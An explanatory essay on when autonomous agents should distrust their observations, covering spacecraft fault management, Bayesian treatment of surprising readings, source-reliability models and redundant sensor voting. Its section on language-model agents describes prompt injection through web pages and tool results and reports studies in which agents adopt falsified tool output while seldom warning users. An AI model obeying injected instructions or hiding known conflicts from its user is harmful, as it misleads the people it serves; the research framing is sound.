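# When should an autonomous AI agent distrust its own observations?

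## What does it mean for an agent to distrust an observation?

An autonomous agent distrusts an observation when it decides to discard it, give it less weight, or look for another source before acting. An agent here is a machine or program that chooses its actions based on the inputs it receives, without a person approving each one. Examples include a lunar lander in its final descent, an autopilot, and a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue and write it) when it searches the web, runs code and sends messages for its user. An agent that acts on every input will eventually act on a bad one, but if it discards every input that surprises it, it will keep relying on outdated information. Engineers of spacecraft and aircraft have worked on this problem for decades, and their accident reports describe both mistakes.

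### One surprising altitude

Suppose a lander is descending to the Moon. Its computer continuously estimates its altitude from measured accelerations and earlier measurements, while a laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground. The two figures match for several minutes. Then the altimeter reads 12 km when the computer's estimate is 9 km. These numbers are invented, but ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes a jump of about this size aboard the company's HAKUTO-R lander.

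Four things could explain the extra 3 km. The world may differ from what the agent expected, because the lander has just crossed the rim of a crater and the ground below is lower. The sensor may be giving a false reading because of a failing component or a stray reflection. Someone may be forging the signal, which engineers call spoofing. That is far-fetched on the Moon but not for an aircraft that navigates by satellite, since a transmitter on the ground can imitate the satellites' signals. Or the agent's estimate of its altitude may be wrong, because small errors have added up and the craft is higher than its computer estimates.

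The altimeter reading is the same in all four cases, but the agent should not always respond the same way. It should believe the altimeter if the ground has dropped or the estimate has drifted, but not if the altimeter is broken or the signal is forged. The cause also affects what the agent should do next. A drifted estimate is a reason to doubt speed and position too, since the computer derives them from the same accelerations, whereas a crater rim is mainly a reason to doubt the map. A broken altimeter can give a wrong reading of any size, while a competent forger picks a value that will pass the checks. Two of these causes can also be present at once.

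A *reading* is a single value or message that reaches the agent from a sensor, tool or other source. The *state estimate* is the agent's current best guess about itself and its surroundings, which it builds from past readings and a model. The *residual* r is the reading z minus the value p predicted from the state estimate. Here, r = z − p = 12 − 9 = 3 km.

The International Federation of Automatic Control's glossary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a residual as a "fault indicator" based on the deviation between measurements and a model's computations. A large residual does not show whether the measurement or the model is wrong, although the name "fault indicator" suggests that the problem is not in the model. The agent also never sees the difference between the reading and the true value, which would be most useful to it. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012),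 a draft guide for the agency's flight projects, takes as a basic premise that fault-detection mechanisms never observe a system's true state and that no single measurement directly indicates it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that must either use or discard a reading can err by discarding a correct one (a *false rejection*) or by acting on a wrong one (a *false acceptance*).

| | The reading is correct | The reading is wrong |
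|---|---|---|
| **The agent acts on it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The agent discards it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues draw the same table for failure alarms in general. They call an alarm without a failure a "false positive" and a failure without an alarm a "false negative". If the alarm is for a sensor failure, and the agent drops any sensor that triggers it, a false positive is a false rejection and a false negative is a false acceptance.

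The simplest test for a reading is a *gate*, a rule that discards it when its residual is larger than some limit T. Suppose that the residuals of correct readings scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 m, and that those of wrong readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 500 m. These figures are again made up, but the arithmetic that follows from them is exact:

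| Limit T | Correct readings the gate discards | Wrong readings the gate lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 200 m | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| 300 m | 0.3% | 45.1% |

The same tradeoff holds without the bell curves. A wider gate accepts every reading that passed before and some that did not. Some of the added readings are correct, so false rejections fall, and some are wrong, so false acceptances rise. As long as correct and wrong readings both occur at every size of residual, changing T cannot lower one error rate without raising the other.

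That holds while the test and the data stay fixed, and most of the engineering in this field changes one of them. A better map narrows the scatter of correct readings because it accounts for the crater rim. A second altimeter provides another reading to compare. NASA also describes "three-strike" counters, which raise an alarm only when a value stays out of bounds several times running. With the 200 m gate above, noise alone pushes a correct reading out of bounds 4.6% of the time, but three times running only about once in ten thousand, provided that each reading's noise is independent of the last. These counters delay the alarm, and they filter out only momentary glitches, since a crater floor or a broken altimeter affects more than three readings.

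Where to put the limit depends on how much harm each error does, and the check can cause harm of its own. Johnson and colleagues worked on the system that decides when to abort a launch of NASA's Space Launch System rocket. They count false alarms, which can end a healthy flight, as a new set of failure scenarios that would not exist without the detector.

### Detect, locate, respond

*Fault management* is the engineering of how a system detects, locates and responds to its own faults. In NASA's description, detection starts with a threshold that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones. A filter, such as the three-strike counter, then screens out false alarms, and a notice goes to whatever part of the system has to act.

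Locating a fault is harder, because many causes produce the same symptom. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a satellite that turns too slowly. A thruster valve may be stuck, debris may be blocking a propellant line, or a valve may have lost power, and the same detector responds to all three. On the Space Launch System, engineers had identified more than 16,000 ways for parts to fail, which they reduced to about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission. Engineers call a set of causes that the available data cannot tell apart an *ambiguity group*. If a group has three equally likely members and the system may act on only one, it will pick the right one a third of the time. The four explanations of the altimeter's jump also form an ambiguity group, but they may not be equally likely.

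The system can mask the failure so that its effects don't spread, as a gate does when it drops a bad reading. It can recover, for instance by switching to a spare. It can also change its goal, as a spacecraft does when it stops its science work and enters *safe mode*, a reduced state in which it protects itself and waits for instructions. NASA treats choosing a response as a separate function, but engineers often make that choice at design time, years before a failure, and have the alarm trigger the response directly. The system has to detect, locate and respond to the failure before the damage becomes irreversible.

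When a unit malfunctions, a spacecraft can often skip most of the diagnosis, since taking the unit out of service may be enough, whatever is wrong inside it. This works because the suspected fault is in a part that has a spare. It works badly for a surprising reading, whose cause may lie outside the spacecraft. If an altimeter reading jumps because the ground has dropped, switching off the altimeter is the wrong response.

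The shortcut appeals to designers partly because people confuse a fault in a part with an anomaly in the data. NASA defines a fault as a physical or logical cause that explains a failure, and a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function. An anomaly is *unexpected* performance, which may be acceptable. For example, an odd but harmless pattern in a spacecraft's power draw is an anomaly but not a failure, while a cooler that runs out of coolant on schedule has failed, but not unexpectedly. The 3 km residual can only be called an anomaly until a person or system has investigated it.

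After an anomaly, the expectation often needs correcting. In what NASA calls *model adjustment*, investigators find the cause of the odd behaviour and engineers change the model so that it no longer counts as odd. The handbook warns of "normalization of deviance", the habit of reclassifying one anomaly after another as normal until nobody sees the danger in them, and names the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as cases. An agent that revises its estimate after every surprise runs a similar risk. It will never reject a true reading, but a fault that grows slowly enough can make its estimate wrong by any amount.

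### What a language-model agent observes

A language-model agent's readings are the results of tool calls, web pages, files, images, and messages from people or other agents. Its state estimate is less clearly defined than a lander's, since it comes partly from what the model learned in training and partly from the text in front of it. The same four explanations apply when a reading conflicts with that estimate. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents factual questions and altered the search results, so that a search for the German chancellor, for example, would return the name of a former one, Olaf Scholz. If an agent remembers a different name, the office may have changed hands again, the page may be out of date, someone may have planted the name, or the agent's memory may be wrong.

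Tools, like sensors, can fail without any sign. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a database that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, after which the agent reports on "the records" as if it had them all. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common agent designs treat a tool's response as an accurate account of what happened.

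Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured something close to both columns of the table of errors. He ran six models, all from 2025 or earlier, through 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks and planted a single fault in most of them. The agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. These agents therefore did poorly both at catching plausible wrong values and at avoiding false alarms. The figures measure only what the agents wrote, and an agent can flag a result and still use it.

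In fault management terms, agents often detect a problem with an observation but fail to respond to it. Yang and colleagues tested agents with a code executor that returned altered numbers. In the runs where one of the Qwen reasoning models adopted the wrong number, it mentioned a conflict 96% of the time, and its reasoning contained the correct value 64% of the time. Across the search and code tests, agents that adopted altered content warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers.

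The same experiments show the difference between rejecting observations more readily and gathering more data. With no special prompt, six models adopted the false answer planted in search results in 75.4% of cases, and answered 94.2% of questions correctly when the results were sound. A prompt to compare results with prior knowledge cut adoption to 67.6%, but it also led to more false rejections, and accuracy on sound results fell to 90.9%. A prompt to verify conflicting results through further tool use cut adoption less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy at 94.2%. With the code executor, however, neither prompt reduced accuracy. The further checks were also not very independent, because the experimenters had fixed one false answer per question and wrote it into the search results.

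Unlike a sensor reading, the text an agent observes can contain instructions. A lander's software treats its altimeter's output only as an altitude, so the worst that output can be is wrong, but a web page can include a sentence telling an agent to forward its user's files. Placing such text in an agent's inputs to make it follow someone else's instructions is called *prompt injection*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The model receives a single stream of text and predicts how it continues. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, therefore says that Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information and need not obey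 them. Claude has to apply this rule by judgement, whereas the lander's software enforces the separation of numbers from commands.

The other difference is that a language-model agent seldom knows how often its sources are wrong. An engineer can test an altimeter over known terrain and record the spread of its errors, which the gate in the example above needs. A web search has no such specification, and its reliability changes with the question. Anthropic's guidance is therefore qualitative: Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Supplying a figure may not help much. When Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to their altered search results and told the models to take them into account, mean adoption was still 71.5% with a score of 0.10, against 73.7% with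 a score of 0.95.

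## How far should one surprising reading change an agent's mind?

A surprising reading should move an agent a long way if a real event would often produce that exact reading and a faulty source seldom would. It also matters how common events and faults are in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, combines the two considerations. For two competing explanations of a reading z, it takes this form:

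P(event | z) / P(fault | z) = [P(event) / P(fault)] × [P(z | event) / P(z | fault)]

P(event | z) is the probability of the event once the agent has seen z, and P(z | event) is the probability of seeing z if the event is real. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds of the event before the reading, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

### Odds before and after the reading

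Suppose, with invented figures, that on any one occasion the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a sensor fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A real event produces a reading like this half the time. A fault can produce almost any value, so it produces one like this only 1 time in 100. The prior odds of an event rather than a fault are 1 to 10, and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. Multiplying them gives new odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the event, or a probability of about 83%.

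Counting cases gives the same answer. In ten million occasions there will be about 1,000 events, which produce 500 such readings, and 10,000 faults, which produce 100. Faults are ten times as common as events, but only about 1% of them produce this reading.

Now suppose that half of all the sensor's faults produce this same reading. The 10,000 faults then produce 5,000 such readings, compared with 500 from the event. The odds that the event is real fall to 1 to 10, or about 9%, even though events and faults are no more common than before. Many sources tend to fail in one particular way. For example, an out-of-date web page about the German chancellor will nearly always name a former chancellor rather than a random person.

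The calculation is also accurate only if it includes every significant cause of the reading. If a healthy sensor in ordinary conditions gave such a reading once in 100,000 occasions, there would be about 100 more false readings, and the odds in the first example would drop from 5:1 to 5:2.

Deliberate attack is the most troublesome cause of false readings to leave out. A forger who wants the agent to believe in the event will pick the reading that the event would produce, so the probability of that reading under attack is close to 1. If attacks happen on 1 occasion in 1,000, then 10 million occasions produce about 10,000 forged readings and 500 true ones, and the odds that the event is real are 1 to 20. Even if attacks happened on only 1 occasion in 20,000, they would produce as many of these readings as the event does. Asking for more detail helps against random faults, which seldom get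 several details right at once, but a well-informed forger will get them all right. The prior probability of an attack is also hard to set, because attacks become more likely as the agent's response becomes more valuable to someone else.

### When repeating the measurement helps

An agent that doubts a reading can measure again, but how much it learns depends on whether a fault would repeat its error. The table continues the first example, where the fault gives such a reading 1 time in 100. It shows the odds in favour of the event after one, two and three matching readings.

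| Matching readings | Faults give a new random value each time | Faults repeat their first value | One fault in ten repeats its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 250 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 3 | 12,500 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |

If errors are random, each matching reading multiplies the odds that the event is real by another factor of 50. If the only possible fault is a stuck sensor, each match halves those odds, because a stuck sensor repeats itself every time, whereas a real event gives a matching reading only half the time. If both faults are possible, the second reading rules out nearly all the random errors if it matches the first. Further matches mostly make a stuck sensor more likely, since real measurements should vary a little.

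A biased sensor is hard to catch because its readings still vary, but around the wrong value. If an altimeter has a random error of 100 m and a constant bias of 300 m, averaging 100 readings shrinks the random error to 10 m but leaves the bias at 300 m, so the agent's estimate is precise but wrong. Ten web pages that copied one mistaken report pose the same problem because they all share its error.

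### From belief to action

The agent still has to decide what to do with an 83% or a 9%. Let q be the probability that the reading is true. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a wrong reading and C_miss the cost of ignoring a correct one, each measured against the cost of the right choice. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, and ignoring the reading has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

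q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false acceptance, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. An agent should then act at 9%, even though the reading is probably wrong. If a false acceptance is 50 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is about 98%, and the 5-to-1 reading is too weak to justify acting. Two well-designed agents can therefore receive the same reading, hold the same belief and respond differently.

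An attacker can also exploit a low threshold. In the example with forged readings, the odds of 1 to 20 are a probability of about 5%, which is still above the 2% threshold, so the agent responds to the forgery. Ignoring the reading would become the better policy only if attacks occurred on more than 1 in 400 occasions.

An agent can act on a reading without fully believing it. An aircraft might climb because there is a 9% chance of an obstacle, but its state estimate should keep that chance at 9%. If it records the obstacle as a fact, it will judge the next reading against a belief that is probably false.

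The formula assumes that the agent has only two options and that the harm from its mistakes adds up. At the 2% threshold, an agent responds to about 50 false alarms for each real event. That is worthwhile if each false alarm does a fiftieth as much harm as a miss, but not if every response burns fuel that the craft cannot replace, or if the operators switch off the alarm after the tenth false alarm. If there is time to take another measurement from a different source, that may be better than either acting or doing nothing.

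### Hume, Price and the ways a source can be wrong

Philosophers have argued about this problem since the eighteenth century, mainly using the example of miracles. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, reprinted 1910), held that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When someone reports seeing a dead man return to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

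An agent that applies Hume's maxim to improbable events in general would compare how rare the event is with how often the source errs. In the first example above, the event is ten times rarer than the fault, so the agent would discard a reading that is probably true.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, traces the trouble with Hume's maxim to the number of forms an error can take. He considers a yes/no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. A wrong result can take only one form, and the maxim correctly implies that a positive result makes the condition more than 50% likely only if the condition is more common than errors. If the test errs once in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false positives for every true one.

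Millican then imagines a newspaper that reports a daily draw with four outcomes of very unequal probability. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the three wrong outcomes, so a given false report accounts for at most a third of its mistakes. An outcome can therefore be nearly three times less likely than a mistake and still be more likely than not to have happened once the newspaper reports it, which contradicts Hume's maxim.

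The main early reply to Hume came from Richard Price, a minister and mathematician. In *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, Stigler (2018) finds that Price wrote roughly half of the essay that introduced Bayes' rule, and that he wrote his part to refute Hume. In a passage that Millican quotes, Price argues that a witness who is wrong one time in ten is equally reliable about anything he reports, however improbable it was beforehand. Price also thought that Hume underrated independent witnesses, whose combined testimony can outweigh a great improbability. The random-error column of the table combines reports in this way, by multiplication.

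Price's rule works for a fair lottery. Each of a million tickets has a tiny chance of winning, but readers are right to believe the newspaper that names the winner, because a misprint could as easily have named any other ticket. His rule fails for the genetic test, where nearly all positive results are false if the test errs once in a thousand. It also fails for Millican's draw, where the newspaper is much more credible when it reports a likely outcome than an unlikely one. Hume's maxim suits sources whose errors all produce the same report, Price's rule suits sources whose errors are spread evenly over equally likely alternatives, and the likelihood ratio works for both.

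In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman sets two conditions for an adequate theory of evidence. It must allow that evidence could establish even a resurrection, and it should give little credence to most actual reports of such events. Bayes' rule can meet both conditions if the agent never sets a prior to exactly zero, since no evidence can then raise it. A program that discards every altitude reading outside a fixed range has in effect set the prior for those altitudes to zero.

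Hume's example of an Indian prince shows how false rejection can seem reasonable to the agent doing it. The prince refused to believe the first reports of frost, which were true, and Hume thinks he "reasoned justly". The prince may have been rational, since he had never seen water freeze and travellers do tell tall stories. He needed evidence that a teller of tall stories could not easily supply, such as a lump of ice.

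### Telepathy and the missing explanations

Very strong evidence for an event can mainly increase the probability that the observation is faulty. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Probability Theory* (2003), in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance predicts 7,420, give or take 77. If chance and telepathy are the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy, written as a decimal, begins with more than 100 nines.

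Jaynes then adds the explanations a reader would think of, including recording errors, a hidden mirror, unreported bad days and outright fraud. He calls them all "deception", even when unintended. Deception can produce a score of 9,410 about as easily as telepathy can, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds between them stay where they started. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. If the prior for deception is, say, 1 in 1,000, the odds after the experiment are still 1 to 10 million against telepathy. A longer run would not change them, because deception would explain that too.

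Jaynes overstates one point when he writes that sensational evidence has the opposite effect from the one intended. With the figures above, the evidence raises the probability of deception from 0.1% to near certainty, but it also raises the probability of telepathy, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million. Both gain at the expense of chance. A reader makes much the same objection in a comment under *converging and diverging views* (2009), a blog post that reprints the opening of Jaynes's next section. A report lowers the probability of what it asserts only if the source is more likely to make that report when the assertion is false than when it is true.

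In the reprinted section, Jaynes insists that evidence be described accurately. A scientist who reads about an experiment learns only that a colleague claims it gave a certain result. Likewise, an agent that searches the web observes only that a page states X, and the truth of X is one of several possible explanations for that statement. Two agents' beliefs can diverge further after they receive identical reports if they disagree about the source. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to confirm that different starting views about reliability are enough to cause this, even when the agents' prior opinions on the question do not affect how they weigh the evidence.

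Suspicion of this kind also leads people to reject the truth. When the French mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. They changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Jaynes had a similar experience. He and a colleague found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, but other researchers did not believe them. He thought they would have accepted a claim of a 50% improvement at once. The two men eventually persuaded the doubters by giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data. This worked because a bogus method would probably have failed on data its inventors had never seen.

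### Judging a source by what it says

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how often its source fails. An agent usually doesn't know this, and it may then use the report itself as evidence about the source, trusting the source more after a plausible report and less after an outlandish one. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two Bayesian models of this strategy.

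In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose statements have nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the agent's prior probability for a claim, t its prior trust that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser would assert the claim, which is normally 0.5. When the source asserts the claim, the agent revises both quantities:

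new belief = h × (t + (1 − t) × a) / (h × t + (1 − t) × a)

new trust = h × t / (h × t + (1 − t) × a)

Trust in the source rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller. If an agent thinks a claim is 10% likely and trusts its source at 80%, a report of the claim raises the agent's belief in it to 50% and lowers its trust in the source to 44%. That seems reasonable, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports the model as a description of how people revise their view of a source.

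The strategy goes wrong when the agent's starting opinion is wrong. Suppose that a claim is true but the agent gives it only 1%, and that a reliable source, again trusted at 80%, asserts it several times. The agent could take the reports one at a time, using its revised belief and trust as the starting point for the next report. Or it could go back to its original priors and evaluate all the reports together. The results, worked out here from the model's assumptions, are very different:

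| Identical true reports | One at a time: belief | One at a time: trust | All together: belief | All together: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 1.3% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 9.8% | almost 0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

An agent that evaluates reports one at a time ends up ignoring a source that has repeated the same true claim ten times. It lowers its trust in the source with each repetition because it loses track of a link created by the first report, which is that if the claim is true, the source is probably reliable. Meanwhile, any source that repeats the agent's mistake gains trust. Evaluating all the reports together preserves the link, and the agent recognizes that a source reporting at random would be very unlikely to give the same answer ten times in a row.

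Merdes and colleagues accept that the joint calculation is correct by Bayesian standards, but they doubt that a real agent can use it, because the agent would have to remember every report and start again from its original priors each time a new one arrived. The model is also brittle. It assumes that a reliable source never contradicts itself, so a single contradiction proves the source is a randomiser and returns the agent's belief to where it began. The favourable result in the table also depends on the randomiser choosing afresh each time, because if unreliable sources got stuck on one answer, ten reports would provide no more evidence than one.

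The other model, by Erik Olsson, allows a source any accuracy from always right to always wrong. Merdes and colleagues simulated both models with agents that started with trust of about two thirds and took ten reports one at a time. They compared these agents with one that never changed its trust. When the agents began with even odds on the claim, revising trust hardly changed their accuracy. No agent learned to recognise a systematically wrong source, although Olsson's model can represent one. An agent that begins with mild trust comes to believe a consistent liar, and then takes the liar's consistency as further evidence of honesty.

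Knowing the true base rate, meaning how often claims of this sort are true, helped Olsson's agents estimate the source's accuracy in some conditions, but it improved their beliefs about the claim much less. When the base rate was very high or very low, the agents that revised their trust virtually ignored the reports, and Olsson's agents did worse than the agent with fixed trust when sources were highly reliable. An agent with strong and usually correct expectations may therefore be the most likely to ignore a good report of an exception.

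An agent can avoid this circularity by comparing a source's past reports with outcomes it has learned about in some other way. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose results developers can check against actual pregnancies. Where no such record exists, as with an unfamiliar web page, how far the agent changes its mind depends largely on its initial trust in the source. A second source may help if its errors have different causes.

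## How does voting among redundant sensors work?

Engineers often check a sensor by adding another that measures the same quantity, and for critical measurements they usually add a third. With three readings, a computer can reject one bad reading by majority vote without knowing how often each sensor fails. Voting works only while most of the sensors are right, so it doesn't protect against sensors that fail together. If several computers count the votes, they must also all use the same readings, which is surprisingly hard to ensure.

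### One cycle of a vote

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lander carries three altimeters and that its computer compares them many times a second. In one cycle, altimeter A reads 9,010 m, B reads 8,990 m and C reads 12,000 m. The computer then works through four steps:

1. It compares the readings in pairs. A and B differ by 20 m, A and C by 2,990 m, and B and C by 3,010 m.
2. It checks each difference against a tolerance, here 150 m, which allows for the normal scatter between healthy sensors. A and B agree, while C disagrees with both and becomes the suspect.
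3. It adds one to C's count of consecutive disagreements. It will exclude C when the count reaches three, and will reset the count if C comes back into line before then.
4. It combines the readings of all the sensors it has not excluded into one altitude for the rest of the software. The median, or middle value, is 9,010 m. The average is 10,000 m.

If C still reads about 12,000 m two cycles later, the computer excludes it and continues with A and B. This *persistence test* works like NASA's three-strike counter. C keeps its vote while the count runs, so the harm it does in the meantime depends on how the computer combines the readings:

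| C reads | Average of A, B and C | Median of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 m | 9,000 m | 9,000 m |
| 12,000 m | 10,000 m | 9,010 m |
| 90,000 m | 36,000 m | 9,010 m |
| 0 m | 6,000 m | 8,990 m |

With three sensors, one bad reading shifts the average by a third of its error, however large that error is, but the median always stays within the range of the two good readings. If the bad reading is outside that range, the median is the good reading closest to it. If the bad reading is inside the range, it becomes the median, which is harmless because it lies between two good readings.

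The median is slightly less accurate than the average when all three sensors are healthy. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 m, the average has a standard deviation of 58 m and the median 67 m. Designers who want the extra accuracy can use the tolerance to remove bad readings and then average the rest. But a bad reading still enters the average if it is within the tolerance or has not yet persisted long enough to be removed.

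*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the AFTI/F-16, a fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy used to test digital flight control in the early 1980s. Each of its three computers averaged the sensor readings it considered good and took a majority vote on on/off signals. On flight 36, the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds and slid sideways at more than 20°, so the fuselage blocked the airflow to a probe on its side. The computers kept including the probe's reading in their averages until its error reached the failure threshold. Because they used this air data to set how strongly they moved the control surfaces, their commands began to differ. The differences stayed small at that speed and attitude, but in several other parts of the flight envelope the same single failure would have shut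 down the whole digital system and left the pilot with a simpler analogue backup.

### Why two sensors cannot settle a disagreement

Once the lander's computer has excluded C, it can still detect the next fault but cannot tell which altimeter is faulty. Suppose A now reads 9,000 m and B reads 7,000 m. At least one of them is wrong, but the difference between them doesn't show which. The median of two numbers is their average, 8,000 m, which is wrong by 1,000 m if either altimeter is right. Rejecting a good sensor by mistake therefore loses more than one good reading, because that sensor could have helped identify the next fault.

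For this reason, earlier aircraft needed at least four channels (a channel is one computer with its own set of sensors) to continue a mission after any two failures. The AFTI/F-16's designers wanted to do this with three, which would be cheaper to buy and maintain. When only two channels remained and they disagreed, the system looked for evidence beyond the two values. For example, each computer could test itself. The system was required to have a 95% chance of remaining fully operational after a second failure of a similar device.

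The software also accounted for which parts depended on which. If a pitch-rate sensor had failed in channel A and a power inverter then failed in channel B, the software attributed any new disagreement about pitch rate to the inverter, and all three computers used the sensor in channel C. If it could not choose between two sensors, it switched to control laws that did not need that measurement.

### When a faulty unit sends each voter a different value

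A computer that counts the votes can also fail, so critical aircraft carry several, and each runs its own vote. Their results can differ if a component has a *Byzantine fault*, which means it gives different values to different observers. The component need not be malicious. A weak transmitter may send a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. The name comes from a story by the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

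Suppose three computers on the lander, A, B and C, vote on whether it has touched down. Contact is just happening, so A's sensor indicates yes and B's still indicates no, though both are healthy. C is faulty and sends yes to A and no to B. A and B both apply the majority rule correctly, but A counts two votes to one for touchdown and orders the engine off, while B counts two to one against and orders it to keep running.

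A and B might try to detect a fault in C by telling each other what it sent. A then has a yes from C and a report from B that C sent no. Either C is faulty and sent two different answers, or C is healthy and B is faulty and misreported C's answer. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. If C is healthy, A has to accept its yes, because a scheme that ignores healthy units is useless. A therefore has to accept the yes when C is faulty too. By the same reasoning, B has to accept the no, and the two healthy computers still disagree. More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty unit can keep its false messages consistent.

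A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. C sends its answer to A, B and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then has three versions of C's answer and takes the majority. If C is faulty and sent yes, no and yes, then A, B and D all have the same three answers and choose yes. If B is the faulty one instead, and C sent yes to everyone, then A has one yes from C and another through D, which outvote anything B sends.

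Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so one fault takes four and two faults take seven. The proof for larger numbers relies on the fact that three computers can't tolerate one fault. If 3f computers could tolerate f faults, three computers could each imitate f of them and so tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Tolerating f faults that only silence a computer takes fewer copies, 2f + 1 according to Canini's *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*.

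The 3f + 1 rule applies when a computer can misreport what another one sent. If each message carries a signature that other computers cannot forge, B cannot invent an answer from C, and A and B can show each other the two contradictory messages that C signed. Three computers are then enough to agree despite one fault.

Aircraft and spacecraft commonly use computers that tolerate Byzantine faults. Existing methods make these computers agree on the sensor data before they act on it, and this extra exchange delays every control cycle and makes control less precise (Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, *IGOR*).

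Having enough units is also not sufficient unless they exchange messages in this way. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner, where computers rather than cables connect the pilot to the control surfaces. The system had enough redundancy in theory to tolerate at least two Byzantine faults, but its designers had not built it to handle such faults, and each fault made two or three supposedly independent units fail at once. The airline industry came close to grounding all aircraft of that type.

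### How healthy channels can reject each other

Channels can disagree even when nothing is broken. The AFTI/F-16's three computers ran on separate clocks because the contractor, General Dynamics, believed that synchronising them would create a single point where lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable all three. The computers therefore sampled the sensors at slightly different times, and got slightly different values when the readings were changing quickly.

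To limit the differences, the computers sampled the sensors at four times the basic control rate of 64 cycles a second. For the fastest stick movement the engineers considered, this kept the channels within 4% of each other. But Mackall (1983) explains in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* that each computer then averaged its own samples and multiplied the result by the large gains in its control laws. With a hypothetical gain of 10, a 2% difference between inputs becomes a 20% difference between commands. A monitor in each computer compared the commands and treated a large enough gap as a computer failure. If a channel's commands for three control surfaces failed this test, the system excluded the whole channel.

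The monitor originally tolerated disagreements of up to 15% of a surface's full range, and a larger one had to last four cycles, or about 62 milliseconds, to count as a failure. This caused false alarms during fast manoeuvres, so the engineers widened the tolerance whenever a surface was moving. If it had moved by 5% of its range in the previous cycle, for example, the tolerance became 20%. The wider tolerance also allowed real failures to cause larger errors. Even at 15%, a failure could move the horizontal tail by 3.75°, which at low altitude and high speed could jolt the aircraft by more than 3 g, far beyond the specification.

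In 118 flights during 1982 and 1983, the fault detection system reported 15 failures that had not happened and one real failure, a pushed-back pin in the wiring. The team never found the cause of three other reports. The false reports came from design errors that showed up when particular timing differences coincided with flight conditions such as sensor noise.

The worst case came on flight 44, when the pilot was holding full rudder at 170 knots, the speed below which the software began to phase out rudder commands. Noise and timing differences gave the three computers airspeeds about 3 knots apart, so each let through a different share of the pilot's command. Each computer used that share as the starting value for a running total. Their commands to the canards, two small fins below the engine inlet, drifted apart, and each computer marked the other two as failed.

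The analogue backup should then have taken over but didn't, because the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures and another software error blocked the switch. Although all the hardware was working, the pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one channel in control.

Such errors were hard to remove, as an earlier fix on the same aircraft shows. A software switch in the roll controls had changed position in one channel but not in the others, so the engineers made the three computers vote on its position. The new software passed its tests, but the same false alarm came back on the first flight that repeated the manoeuvre. The computers voted correctly but then used the old, unvoted value. The tests missed this because they did not reproduce the sensor noise that had triggered the original failure.

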